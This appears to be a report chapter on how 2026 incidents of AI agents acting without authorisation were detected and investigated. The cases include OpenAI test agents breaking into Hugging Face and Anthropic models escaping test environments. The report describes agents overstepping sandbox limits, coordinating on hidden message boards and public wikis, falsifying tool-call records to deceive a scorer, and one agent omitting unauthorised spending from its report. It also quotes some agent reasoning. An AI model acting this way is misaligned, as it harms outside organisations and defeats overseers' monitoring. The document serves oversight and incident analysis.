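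Stored transcripts can also be checked later if a monitor fails. From May 2025 to April 2026, a setting for outside contractors who rated Anthropic's models turned off both the classifiers that block dangerous biological content and the record of what those classifiers would have flagged. About 50,000 people took part in roughly 133 million exchanges during that time. Because Anthropic had kept transcripts, it could later run a new classifier over them. Excluding deliberate safety tests, the classifier flagged 62 transcripts, and the company found no evidence of concerning misuse in them.

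Thirty days would often be too short for such a search. One of Anthropic's own cybersecurity incidents happened in January 2026, and the company found it only in August, in transcripts it would no longer have had if it deleted them after a month. Keeping records longer helps investigators but also means a theft could expose more data, and EU data protection law doesn't allow a company to keep personal data for longer than it needs it.

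Employees lose privacy too. Anthropic wants AI to search its central records for concerning behaviour by "insiders (both human and AI)", so a system built partly to supervise agents will also supervise staff. Automated reading means fewer people see the records, but employees may still write more guardedly.

An operator can reduce these drawbacks by handling parts of the record differently. The invoice company could keep tool calls, approvals and payment references for a year in a form its reviewers can read. It could encrypt the invoices and reasoning traces, and require two people to agree before anyone opens them. The clerk would then need permission for each full transcript she checked, which would protect suppliers but slow down her spot checks.

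## What investigators could reconstruct of the July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had kept most of the agents' transcripts, including their reasoning, and investigators had far more computing power for reading them than most operators could afford. The case is therefore a good guide to how much an investigation can recover under favourable conditions. Before the break-in, OpenAI's staff had looked into two alerts about agents in the same test, and testing continued after both.

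### From a cybersecurity test to a break-in

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must exploit one specified weakness in a program to retrieve a secret string, called a flag. OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents in separate sandboxes with no internet access. The agents could install software through Artifactory, a package store inside OpenAI's network.

Some of the tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of them had never been solved by any model in its internal tests. Agents stuck on such tasks looked for ways to cheat, and some discovered that they could leave one another messages in Artifactory, which they used to share findings and divide up work. They also got onto the internet, where they found access keys that Hugging Face users had accidentally exposed. Between 11 and 13 July, they ran commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production systems and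 downloaded four private code repositories.

### The alerts before the break-in

OpenAI's technical report gives this sequence of detection, apart from the date on which Hugging Face shut the agents out.

| Date | What happened | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert about scanning inside OpenAI's research network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using Artifactory as a message board. On-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop |
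| 5 July | A second alert followed after the agents' traffic crashed Artifactory | Responders found an unauthorised administrator account, took the system offline and blocked the weakness behind it. Testing resumed on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detected the intrusion and shut the agents out on 13 July |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion without knowing whose agents were responsible | The next day, OpenAI asked as a customer whether its own data was affected |
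| 19 July | A third alert pointed to unusual account activity inside OpenAI | Responders began stopping ExploitGym runs about five and a half hours later |
| 20 July | OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files | It contacted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of them |

The responders on 27 June had identified the message board that later made an attack on this scale possible. Yet OpenAI reports that in early July, the leaders in charge of incident detection and response did not know about the board or what communication between agents might mean. The information seems to have stayed with the people who handled the first alert. Around 26 May, another internal team had already seen an agent using a message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

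In July, responders treated the problem mainly as a security flaw. They found the weakness, blocked it, reported it to Artifactory's developer and restarted the tests on a clean copy of the system. The security work was competent, but it left the agents with impossible tasks and a tendency to look for ways round them. Agents reached the internet again shortly after midnight UTC on 8 July and had a new message board by that afternoon.

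OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some of the early signals could have triggered an earlier response. It doesn't report how many other alerts the on-call staff were handling in June, or how often such alerts turned out to be harmless. Without those figures, an outsider can't tell whether letting the run continue was careless or a reasonable decision that turned out badly.

About nine days passed between the agents' first command on a Hugging Face system and OpenAI's discovery that its own agents were probably responsible. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, highlights that OpenAI found out when it asked Hugging Face to revoke the stolen credentials and learned that they had already been revoked. Hugging Face had noticed the harm first, as the victim is meant to under McCubbins and Schwartz's "fire alarm" model of oversight, but it hadn't known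 whom to complain to. OpenAI made its role public on 21 July.

### Three investigations with different records

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that a language model sorting through the company's security data helped it spot the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to analyse a log of more than 17,000 of the intruder's actions, which took hours instead of days. On 16 July, it still didn't know which model had carried out those actions.

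Hugging Face published a fuller timeline on 27 July. Schneier (2026), in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*, quotes its account of reconstructing about 17,600 actions, in about 6,280 clusters, from the agents' logs on a code sandbox they had used. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* (2026) gives daily totals. The agents took 7,677 actions (44% of the total) on 11 July, the busiest day, and 4,914 over 9 and 10 July, before they had entered Hugging Face's production systems. Those systems could not have recorded the agents' preparations elsewhere, so the sandbox logs extended the investigation back by two days.

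OpenAI had the widest range of records, including the test runs, network activity and files the agents had stored outside its systems. It hired the security company CrowdStrike to help validate its main findings. OpenAI's table of events begins on 20 April, when an agent first wrote a file to Artifactory.

OpenAI also invited in outside researchers. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the six days they spent at OpenAI's offices over three visits. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt for Redwood Research, an AI safety research organisation. They could ask for data and question OpenAI's researchers, but could not search its systems themselves.

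| | Hugging Face | OpenAI | METR and Redwood |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main records | Its own security data and the agents' sandbox logs | Test runs, system and network records, and the agents' stored files | About 1,300 transcripts with reasoning, and 1.2 million message-board entries |
| Main period | 9–13 July | 20 April to 20 July | 7–13 July |
| Strongest on | What the intruder did | How the agents got out, and how staff responded | How the agents worked together, and why |
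| Main weakness | Little direct evidence of motive | The company was describing its own conduct | OpenAI supplied the data and set limits on the work |

The accounts agree closely on some important times. OpenAI puts the first leak of data from a Hugging Face server at 04:38 UTC on 11 July and the agents' first command there at 16:07. Wijk and colleagues give about 04:40 and 16:00. This agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent accounts would provide, because Wijk and colleagues took some technical details from the two companies' timelines. The accounts differ on how many working Hugging Face keys an agent shared on 10 July. OpenAI counts 14, while Wijk and colleagues mention two.

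### How 100 messages exposed a gap in the data

Wijk and colleagues needed to know whether they had transcripts for most of the agents involved. On their first two visits they had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Such a search can miss agents whose actions nobody thought to look for.

Investigators tested how complete the transcripts were by picking 100 messages at random from the message board and trying to trace each one to the agent that wrote it. They could trace only three of the 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to a transcript. Because the sample was so small, the true share could plausibly have been anywhere from 4% to 48%, but even at the top of that range, more than half of the activity was missing. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 messages about the attack and traced 25% of them. It estimated that the transcripts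 covered roughly 30% of the agents' activity.

OpenAI then supplied another 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total to about 1,300. This time they included every ExploitGym run by the two models involved from 7 to 13 July that matched a simple text search for the main message board. Wijk and colleagues repeated the test with 100 new random messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had written them. For six more, they found the likely agent but not the action, mostly because part of the transcript was missing. They could not trace the last one.

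Random samples are poor at catching a single rare fraud, but the investigators were estimating a large share, and 100 messages are enough for that, however large the board is. If 10% of the messages had come from authors missing from the new set, a random sample of 100 would have contained at most one untraceable message only about once in 3,000 attempts.

The test also worked because the board and the transcripts recorded the same activity separately, as the bank's list of payments and the agent's log did at the invoice company. A clerk there would have to pick payments from the bank's list and look for them in the log. If she picked entries from the log instead, she might find payments that never happened, but not payments missing from the log.

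Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents in their transcripts wrote "well over 95%" of the relevant messages. The sample alone doesn't quite justify this, because one untraced message in 100 is still compatible with about 5% coming from missing agents. The tracing was also done by an AI agent, which in the first test missed some matches that OpenAI later found, making the data look less complete than it was. False matches would have the opposite effect.

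The test provides little evidence about agents that read the board without posting or that communicated only elsewhere. OpenAI also supplied both sets of records. An investigator could make a more independent check by picking 100 of the 17,600 actions in Hugging Face's records at random and looking for each one in OpenAI's transcripts.

Even so, the test greatly improved the investigation. Wijk and colleagues had been willing to publish with the smaller set if they described its limits. They learned only with the larger set that agents had successfully falsified parts of their own transcripts.

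### What the transcripts and messages established

The 1.2 million message-board entries were mostly fragments of files. After reassembling them, Wijk and colleagues counted more than 70,000 messages and files from about 1,200 agents. About 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Around 95% of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be persistent, and nearly all the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol.

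The records also show how quickly the attack spread. Of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, more than 90% joined in. One agent had sent hundreds of assignments to others before the attack, mostly for projects to cheat the test. Nine of 30 randomly sampled agents had at some point received work that originated with it. An investigator who read each transcript separately could easily have missed how the agents were organised.

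The evidence for these findings varies in strength.

| Finding | How the investigators reached it | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,200 agents used the main board | Transcripts that matched a text search, checked by tracing messages | Agents that used only other channels are missing |
| About 700 joined the attack | A language model classified activity in every transcript | Nobody reports the classifier's error rate, and some agents may have joined only briefly |
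| Agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored | Their reasoning and messages, mostly passages that AI readers had selected | The selection may be unrepresentative |
| No agent tried to alert a human | An AI search found three to six agents that considered it, and none that did it | The search may have missed cases |

Wijk and colleagues found from the transcripts that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how an automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the flag for any task, but they believed that the scorer would read their transcripts and reject a flag they had obtained improperly. As far as Wijk and colleagues understand, OpenAI wasn't running such a check, and the agents could have passed by submitting the flags they had. Hugging Face believed that the agent wanted to steal the test's solutions, according to the passage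 that Schneier quotes, and OpenAI's report gives a similar explanation.

To Hugging Face, an agent that downloads test data to study the scoring looks much like one that downloads it to copy the answers. Investigators could tell the difference from the agents' reasoning traces. Earlier experiments found that traces can leave out what influenced a model, but in this case other evidence supports them. The agents gave one another much the same explanation on the board, and they had little reason to steal answers they already had.

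The traces also contain evidence that agents knew they were exceeding their instructions. One acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond the intended scope, then added: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Other agents occasionally held back, and one vetoed a plan to email a data owner because it considered this social engineering. Wijk and colleagues found that such concerns rarely changed what the agents did.

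### What the records could not settle

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which OpenAI said it could not recover within the time available. Wijk and colleagues estimated them from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example by checking the computer's date. They assumed that the steps between two such moments were evenly spaced.

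To test this method, they hid about 139,000 known times, one at a time, and estimated each from its neighbours. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds, 99.8% were within five minutes, and the worst was off by about nine hours. But known times tend to cluster, so the test mostly covered the stretches that were easiest to estimate. The estimates are accurate enough to show that the attack grew on 11 July, but not always to show which of two agents made a discovery first.

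Most of the transcripts were also missing a small amount of activity. Some stopped too early. In other cases, the system had reset an agent's working environment to an earlier state, which erased both the recent record and the agent's memory of it. One agent later noticed messages of its own that it did not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets removed 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board.

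Some agents communicated outside the main message board, using other parts of Artifactory or external services. OpenAI estimates that the board held at least 95% of the unauthorised communication within Artifactory, a figure that Wijk and colleagues find plausible but did not check carefully. OpenAI did not copy the board until 20 July, a day after agents had gained enough access to edit or delete its messages. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the copy in any important way, but they can't rule it out.

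At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once, including all 11 that AI readers had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know which. The cause matters because an operator trying to learn how to stop such an attack would need to know whether someone had intervened or the agents had stopped by accident.

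### Falsified records of tool calls

Wijk and colleagues found at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total, in which an agent had successfully falsified a tool call. Some showed one command when the agent had run another, and others showed a result that the recorded command had not produced.

The falsified calls that Wijk and colleagues found were small, easily recognised tests. The agents said they aimed to fool the automated scorer, and there was little sign that they wanted to deceive human investigators. Many agents also wanted to erase earlier entries, but Wijk and colleagues found no case in which they succeeded.

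The true number of affected transcripts is probably higher than 96. The AI search that found them missed at least one known case, and more careful falsification would have been harder to detect. Wijk and colleagues think that if agents had managed to hide large-scale falsification, the transcripts would probably also contain some partly successful attempts, and they found none. This argument is reasonable, but it assumes that agents would have made those attempts where the investigators could see them.

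Falsified entries also make the unaltered ones less reliable as evidence. Suppose the invoice agent's transcript says that it compared a supplier's account number with the register and found a match. If the agent could have faked that entry, an investigator needs the register's own log to know whether the check took place, even if the transcript is tamper-evident.

In their reasoning, the agents openly discussed falsifying tool calls, and their preparations for doing so also appeared in the transcript. A search found no evidence that they had tried to manipulate the reasoning itself. An investigator who had kept only the tool calls and their results would have had fewer clues that some of them were false, so the usual advice to trust what an agent did over what it said in its reasoning fit this case poorly.

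OpenAI's report is more reassuring. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs its graders or monitors see. Both accounts could be correct if those logs differ from the transcripts Wijk and colleagues read, but neither report explains the difference. The reports were published at the same time, and Wijk and colleagues had not seen OpenAI's beforehand.

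### Relying on AI to read the logs

Many of the transcripts were several million tokens long. If each were only one million tokens, or roughly 750,000 words, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 65,000 hours to get through all 1,300 once, which is more than 30 years of full-time work.

Wijk and colleagues gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI provided the computing credits for free, worth about $400,000 in total, or about $300 per transcript. The AI readers searched every transcript for 12 kinds of behaviour, such as deceiving humans or helping other agents, and wrote well over a thousand pages of analysis, more than the investigators had time to read. The investigators read many of the board's messages themselves, but only selected parts of the transcripts, usually ones an AI reader had pointed out.

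The investigators noticed some of the AI readers' mistakes late. One reader left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. An early search for deception also missed the falsified tool calls.

The AI readers also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and had given the change a harmless-looking description. The first reader did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reader suggested that the first may have overstated the problem, partly because other agents on the message board had approved the change.

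GPT-5.6 Sol was also one of the two models that took part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that their readers were lying to protect other agents, but they aren't confident they would have noticed. A reader based on a different company's model would have reduced this risk, though it could still have made ordinary mistakes.

The investigators believe that a reasonable person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but that a similar investigation in the same six days would have been "completely infeasible" without AI. Both claims are plausible. The investigation's numbers deserve more confidence than its general descriptions of the agents' attitudes, because simple counts and the message-tracing test are easier to check than a summary of why hundreds of agents acted.

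Commercial models refused to analyse Hugging Face's logs because the logs contained real attack commands, and the models' safety filters could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model that it could run on its own computers. Wijk and colleagues also ran into such filters until OpenAI gave them access without the filters. Before an incident, an operator can choose and test a model that will read its security logs.

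### The limits OpenAI set

Wijk and colleagues agreed with OpenAI to answer seven questions, covering the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, cooperation and the role of the test. OpenAI set the period they would examine, 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the agents' later attack on OpenAI's own systems.

The agreement also excluded OpenAI's safeguards, its investigation and its plans to prevent a repeat. The alerts of 27 June and 5 July fell within the agreed dates, but the seven questions did not cover how well staff had handled them. The most detailed public account of the staff's decisions is therefore OpenAI's own.

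OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from the report. The private version contained more than 100 excerpts from the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI limited the public version to 30. It also removed some details of the methods, including how Wijk and colleagues estimated the length of the stretches lost to resets, so outsiders can't fully check that estimate. Wijk and colleagues state that, except where they noted it, nothing else OpenAI removed was important to their conclusions, but readers can't verify this.

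The investigators write that they did not want to discourage AI companies from inviting outside researchers in after future incidents, and that this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions. They stand by their conclusions. They deserve credit for disclosing this pressure, but investigators with a legal right to the records would have felt less of it.

OpenAI was also more open than the terms required. It invited the team back twice and supplied the data the second completeness test needed. The published report includes findings that are awkward for the company, such as the falsified transcripts. It is a much stronger account of what the agents did than OpenAI's report alone would have been. But to find out why the run continued after 27 June, an investigator would have to interview the on-call staff and read what they wrote to one another that day.

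## Unauthorised agent actions found weeks or months later

OpenAI took about nine days to discover that its own agents were probably behind the intrusion at Hugging Face. Operators took much longer to find several other unauthorised actions that became public in 2026. In most of these cases, the operators already had records of the agent's actions, but nobody had searched them.

### Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs

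On 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face intrusion, Anthropic began reviewing its past cybersecurity tests to check whether any of its models had reached the internet from a test environment that should have been sealed off. It found suspicious transcripts the same day and stopped all its cybersecurity tests. The next day it identified three incidents across six of the 141,006 runs it reviewed. The earliest incident dated from April.

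In each test, a model had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic told the models they were in a simulation without internet access. But Anthropic had misunderstood the arrangements with Irregular, the company that built the environments, and the machines were online.

In four runs, Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its fictional target and attacked a real company whose web address matched the fictional name. It collected login credentials and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. In all four runs it identified the company as real at some point but continued the attack.

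Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, the public library that programmers use to install Python software. Fifteen real systems ran the package within about an hour. One belonged to a security company, and the model used credentials stolen from that system to get further into the company's systems. In the third incident, an unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, but stopped when it concluded that the company was real.

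A person who opened these transcripts would have had a good chance of noticing the problem. Mythos 5 needed an email address to register with PyPI, and a phone number to get the email address. It tried several ways to raise money for a phone number before it found a free email provider that worked. Anthropic thinks a human participant would probably have realised that this was no longer an exercise. An automated monitor might still have missed it, since the model's reasoning misled the monitor that Anthropic later ran on this transcript.

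Anthropic accepts that it could have found the problem sooner. It says real-time monitoring of the test logs would have helped, and that both it and Irregular could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Network logs would probably have been the easiest to check, because any connection to an outside address from an environment that is supposed to be offline is a fault, and software can detect one without interpreting what the model wrote.

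Neither company knew that the machines were online, so neither had an obvious reason to check whether a model had used the internet. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to check, which took about a day using records that went back to April. By the earlier calculation, a small random sample would probably have missed all six runs.

An operator can find such questions before a competitor has an accident by listing the assumptions it relies on and searching its records for exceptions to each one. The invoice company, for example, assumes that its agent never pays more than £5,000 without a signature and never edits the supplier register. Software could check both every night against the bank's list of payments and the register's history. This works only for assumptions that someone has written down, and only if the search, unlike Anthropic's in July, covers all the records.

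### Messages on a German wiki

According to *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (Willison, 2026), agents began posting links on 24 May on DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for software developers that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. They had permission to read the web for research tasks, but OpenAI had meant to prevent them from posting on it. A moderator noticed the posts on 2 June and removed them. Activity surged on 16 June, and the agents made about 13,000 edits over the next week. They noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order and began making backup copies with names starting with ZZZ. Activity stopped on 22 June, apart from a final burst on 1 and 2 July.

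The agents' messages suggest that their tasks had a time limit and that they left answers for one another to save time. They also shared ways around OpenAI's restrictions. Published counts range from more than 15,000 edits to nearly 20,000 posts.

Four outside researchers found the wiki in late August without access to OpenAI's records. After the Hugging Face intrusion, they had started looking for signs of agents on the open web. They asked a language model which kinds of website might let an agent write when it was only supposed to read, and old wikis were among its suggestions. According to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), the researchers used the wiki's edit history to rebuild pages that had since disappeared. *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* reports that they counted 3,700 different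 names that agents had given themselves.

The Next Web's *No monitoring system caught the German wiki* points out that the evidence linking the agents to OpenAI was circumstantial. About half the accounts had names that implied a link to the company, and much of the traffic in the server logs came from a Microsoft cloud service that OpenAI uses. Anyone can choose such a name, and many companies use the same service. OpenAI settled the question by confirming the incident in early September.

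The public edit history preserved what the agents posted, but not the instructions they had received or most of what they did elsewhere. Willison wonders how so many agents ended up on the same obscure wiki. He suggests that training may have taught later agents to look there, but only OpenAI could confirm this.

It is also unclear when OpenAI found out. *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the agents' activity stopped abruptly after people or entities linked to OpenAI visited the wiki. The researchers infer that employees discovered the agents and shut them down. If the shutdown was on 22 June, OpenAI detected the activity about four weeks after it began on DSEWiki, then waited 75 days to acknowledge it publicly. Reuters reported on 4 September that officials had learned of the incident "weeks ago", which could instead mean August. In that case,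 detection took more than two months.

Reuters' anonymous sources also said some investigators had wanted to look into such activity more widely but met resistance inside the company, including from legal advisers. OpenAI denied that its legal team had discouraged an investigation. According to NDTV's *Ignored Orders, Concealed Mistakes*, OpenAI later said it hadn't disclosed the wiki because the activity was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported.

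Blumenthal (2026), a US senator, wrote to OpenAI on 9 September to ask when it had learned of the agents' activity and how it had failed to notice so many messages. If employees shut the agents down in June, they had noticed the activity, and the main failure was not telling others. OpenAI's security tools raised alerts about the Hugging Face agents from 27 June, although staff did not understand them. The Next Web therefore goes too far in arguing that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had ever found such a breakout through automated detection.

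Researchers soon traced what seemed to be the same group of agents to at least 12 more websites (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI’s rogue AI agents reached at least 12 more websites, researchers say*). One was a high school teacher's chemistry wiki, which agents edited nearly 30 times from May to July. Another was Vanderbilt University's website, whose public statistics page had recorded agents' queries for FBI crime data, along with someone's access key. That page gave outsiders a better record than OpenAI had published, although nobody had built it to supervise AI agents.

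### The Australian Medicare portal

In the early hours of 19 June, Australian time, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending tried and failed to get non-public data from a government health institute. It then turned to a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to make the portal's server carry out its instructions without an account or password.

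Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses almost 100 pages of emails and text messages, which the government released in November, to reconstruct what followed. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. On 10 September the team emailed Services Australia at an address for cybersecurity tips from the public. Staff found the email almost 36 hours later, in a daily sweep of the inbox. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

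OpenAI could investigate and restrain its agents, and it knew of the problem after at most 54 days. Only Services Australia could repair the portal, and it learned of the problem after 84 days. The portal went offline 88 days after the agent got in, and until then anyone else who discovered the weakness could have used it too.

OpenAI told the agency that it had found no evidence of access to patient-level records, personal information or credentials. On 18 September, Services Australia was still reviewing its own logs to check whether the agent had done anything beyond what OpenAI described. If the agency had kept those logs for only 30 days, it would have had to rely on OpenAI's account.

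### Images without a known owner

OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that agents in its research environment had posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites. The company counted 53 instances. Most outlets report this as 53 images, but *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (The Brussels Times, 2026) notes that it could mean 53 users with several images each. The links weren't publicly listed, and the hosting companies had removed most of the images before the disclosure.

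The users had allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models, and OpenAI had run the images through a filter that removes names, contact details and other identifying data. As a result, it could not notify the affected users. PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from "reassociating" the images with the people who provided them.

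The filter protects users from anyone who sees the training data, including an agent that posts it online, but it also prevents the company from warning them about a leak. An operator could instead replace each user's name with a code and lock the list of codes away for emergencies, though that list could also be stolen. For ordinary photographs, permanently separating names from the data may well be better. A locked list makes more sense for invoices, because a supplier needs to know about a leak to change its bank details.

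OpenAI didn't disclose when its agents posted ChatGPT users' images online, so nobody outside the company can calculate how long it took to discover them. Khaleej Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents posted ChatGPT user images online in error* (2026) reports only that the posts came before the company tightened security in August.

### What the affected organisations noticed

The operators' slowness would have mattered less if the affected organisations had raised the alarm, but most seem not to have noticed. The two organisations that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected its models' activity, and Services Australia learned of the agent's visit from OpenAI.

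On 15 October, India's national cybersecurity agency, CERT-In, issued an advisory describing the same pattern. During research and evaluation, AI agents had reached the live systems of Indian organisations and read business records, including personal data, using credentials the organisations had left exposed. None of the organisations had detected the access. In every case, an AI developer disclosed it after an internal review.

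CERT-In's finding shows that victims can miss this kind of access, but not what share of them do, because CERT-In grouped these incidents together on the basis that AI developers had disclosed them. An organisation that caught an agent on its own might have blocked it as an ordinary intruder and never learned that an AI company was responsible, so it would not appear in the group.

Some outsiders noticed quickly. PyPI's security systems removed the malicious package after about an hour, the wiki's moderator saw the first posts within nine days, and Hugging Face detected its intruders within about two days. In all three cases, the agents had left something visibly wrong. An agent that reads a database with a valid password looks like a user, which may explain why the Indian organisations noticed nothing. Even when an outsider detects a problem, the agent's operator may not hear about it. PyPI,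 for example, could remove a package without finding out who had made it.

When an operator warns a victim, the victim needs its own logs to check the warning. Mint's *CERT-In issues critical alert after autonomous AI agents access live systems* reports that CERT-In advised organisations to keep logs for at least 180 days. That minimum would easily have covered the Medicare case, but not an action in January that an AI developer discovered in August, at least 182 days later.

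Monitoring on the operator's side can be much faster. While the UK's AI Security Institute was testing an OpenAI model, the model used real external accounts and services outside the permitted range. OpenAI reports that the institute's security monitoring picked up unusual data transfers on 28 July, and that staff contained the activity within about an hour of detection. The institute was monitoring data leaving its network, so detection did not depend on anyone reading the transcript. The staff who saw the alert could also stop the tests.

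### Comparing the delays

The table gives the detection lag wherever the published dates allow a calculation. A range means that only the month is public.

| Case | Action | Who found it, and when | Detection lag | What prompted the search | Records | Still unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's tests, first three incidents | April or later | Anthropic, 24 July | 85–114 days for the earliest | OpenAI's disclosure | Transcripts | Whether the third organisation had noticed |
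| Anthropic's tests, fourth incident | January | Anthropic, August | 182–242 days | Transcripts missing from the July search | Transcripts | Whether harder-to-spot cases remain |
| German wiki | From 24 May | Moderator, 2 June; researchers, late August; OpenAI, date not public | 9 days; about 3 months; unknown | Unwanted posts; a search of the open web | Edit history and server logs | When OpenAI found out |
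| Medicare portal | 19 June | OpenAI, by 12 August | At most 54 days | Review of past runs | OpenAI's run records and the portal's logs | Why OpenAI took 29 more days to notify the agency |
| User images | Before the August security changes | OpenAI, by 25 September | Unknown | Review of past runs | Run records without users' identities | Whose images they were |
| Hugging Face | 11 July | Hugging Face, by 13 July; OpenAI, 20 July | 2 days; 9 days | Security monitoring at both companies | Transcripts and both companies' logs | The exact times of many actions |
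| Indian organisations | Not public | AI developers, dates not public | Unknown | Internal reviews | Developers' records | Names, dates and number of cases |

The length of the lags depends heavily on when the companies searched. Anthropic searched in July, so it found an April incident about three months after it happened. If it had run the same search at the end of every month, it could have found that incident within about 30 days. The search took about a day, so repeating it monthly would probably have required only modest effort.

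### Finding out and telling others

A long gap between an action and its announcement can come from slow detection, slow disclosure or both. Anthropic took about three months to find the April incident, but wrote to the affected organisations three days after finding it and told the public three days after that. Earlier searches would have removed most of the delay. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the Medicare incident and another 29 to notify the agency, and better monitoring would not have shortened those 29 days.

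Some of OpenAI's other disclosures took longer still. On 16 September it published six reports of unexpected model behaviour alongside *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Financial Express' *Self-generated prompts & deception* lists the date OpenAI discovered each case, which for several was 25 May, 114 days before publication. In one of these, a model uploaded a file to the internet so that it could cite the file as a source. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* describes what seems to be the same case and dates it to October 2025. If it is the same case, OpenAI took about seven months to find it and almost four more to publish it.

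Late disclosure can delay detection elsewhere. Anthropic searched its records because of OpenAI's public disclosure, so an earlier disclosure might have prompted an earlier search. But the cases OpenAI found on 25 May might not have had the same effect, because they included file uploads and the use of an exposed access key, which are less alarming than a break-in at another company.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, admitted on 25 September that the company had not reviewed and disclosed incidents as quickly as it would have liked. He said it had to balance transparency against the work of assessing a massive volume of data. OpenAI could still have told Services Australia in August that the portal had a serious flaw and sent the details later. Early accounts are often wrong and can point attackers to an unfixed weakness, which are good reasons to delay a public announcement but weak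 reasons to delay a private warning to the agency that runs the vulnerable server.

Reporting deadlines would address this kind of delay. The EU's AI Act requires serious incidents to be reported within 15 days, or within two days for the most severe. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report from OpenAI about the German wiki, but would not say when the report arrived. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project, an AI watchdog, told Nolan that the transparency laws passed in the US so far would not cover such events.

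OpenAI's new framework is voluntary. According to an Australian official's email, which cited news reports, it sets deadlines of six business days for incidents that are ready to disclose and 12 for those that need a minor investigation. If the longer deadline had run from 12 August, it would have expired on 28 August, almost two weeks before OpenAI wrote to Services Australia.

### How typical these cases are

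Nearly all of these actions happened during tests and training at a few AI companies, often with models that lacked the safeguards of released products. They became public because someone found and disclosed them. They show that an unauthorised action can stay hidden for months in an operator's own records, but not how often that happens. OpenAI similarly warned that its six reports should not be taken as evidence of how often its models misbehave.

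The typical delay is just as hard to estimate. Published delays may look too long because faults that an operator catches within minutes are less likely to become news, or too short because they exclude actions that nobody has found yet. OpenAI had identified about two dozen incidents by mid-September, according to a Reuters source briefed on its investigation and cited in Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet*. The number was still rising, and the company expected its review to take months.

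There is much less evidence from ordinary workplaces. TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* describes an engineer who asked a coding assistant to review proposed software changes. The assistant needed one access token, but it read the whole file containing the token, including production passwords, and sent the contents to an outside AI service. It did this in ten sessions over three weeks. The account comes from NordLayer, which has a commercial interest in the story because its own monitoring product uncovered the case.

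In a later session, the assistant exposed more passwords, admitted that it had leaked secrets and recommended replacing them. Operators can't count on such an admission. Ofonagoro (2026) reports in *OpenAI Agent Used Test Crypto Wallet Without Permission* that an OpenAI research agent spent test cryptocurrency without authorisation and left the spending out of its report.

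## Accident inquiries into organisations that stopped checking

Most of the operators in these recent cases had records that nobody had searched. Inquiries into older accidents describe in more detail how an organisation gets into that position. Unlike a lone tired reviewer, who can miss a fault without noticing, an organisation usually stops looking through a series of decisions, such as accepting a defect, moving a member of staff or not paying for data, often with a sensible reason for each.

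### How NASA came to accept burnt seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people on board. The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied the decisions behind the launch, and her 1996 book popularised the idea of normalisation of deviance, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

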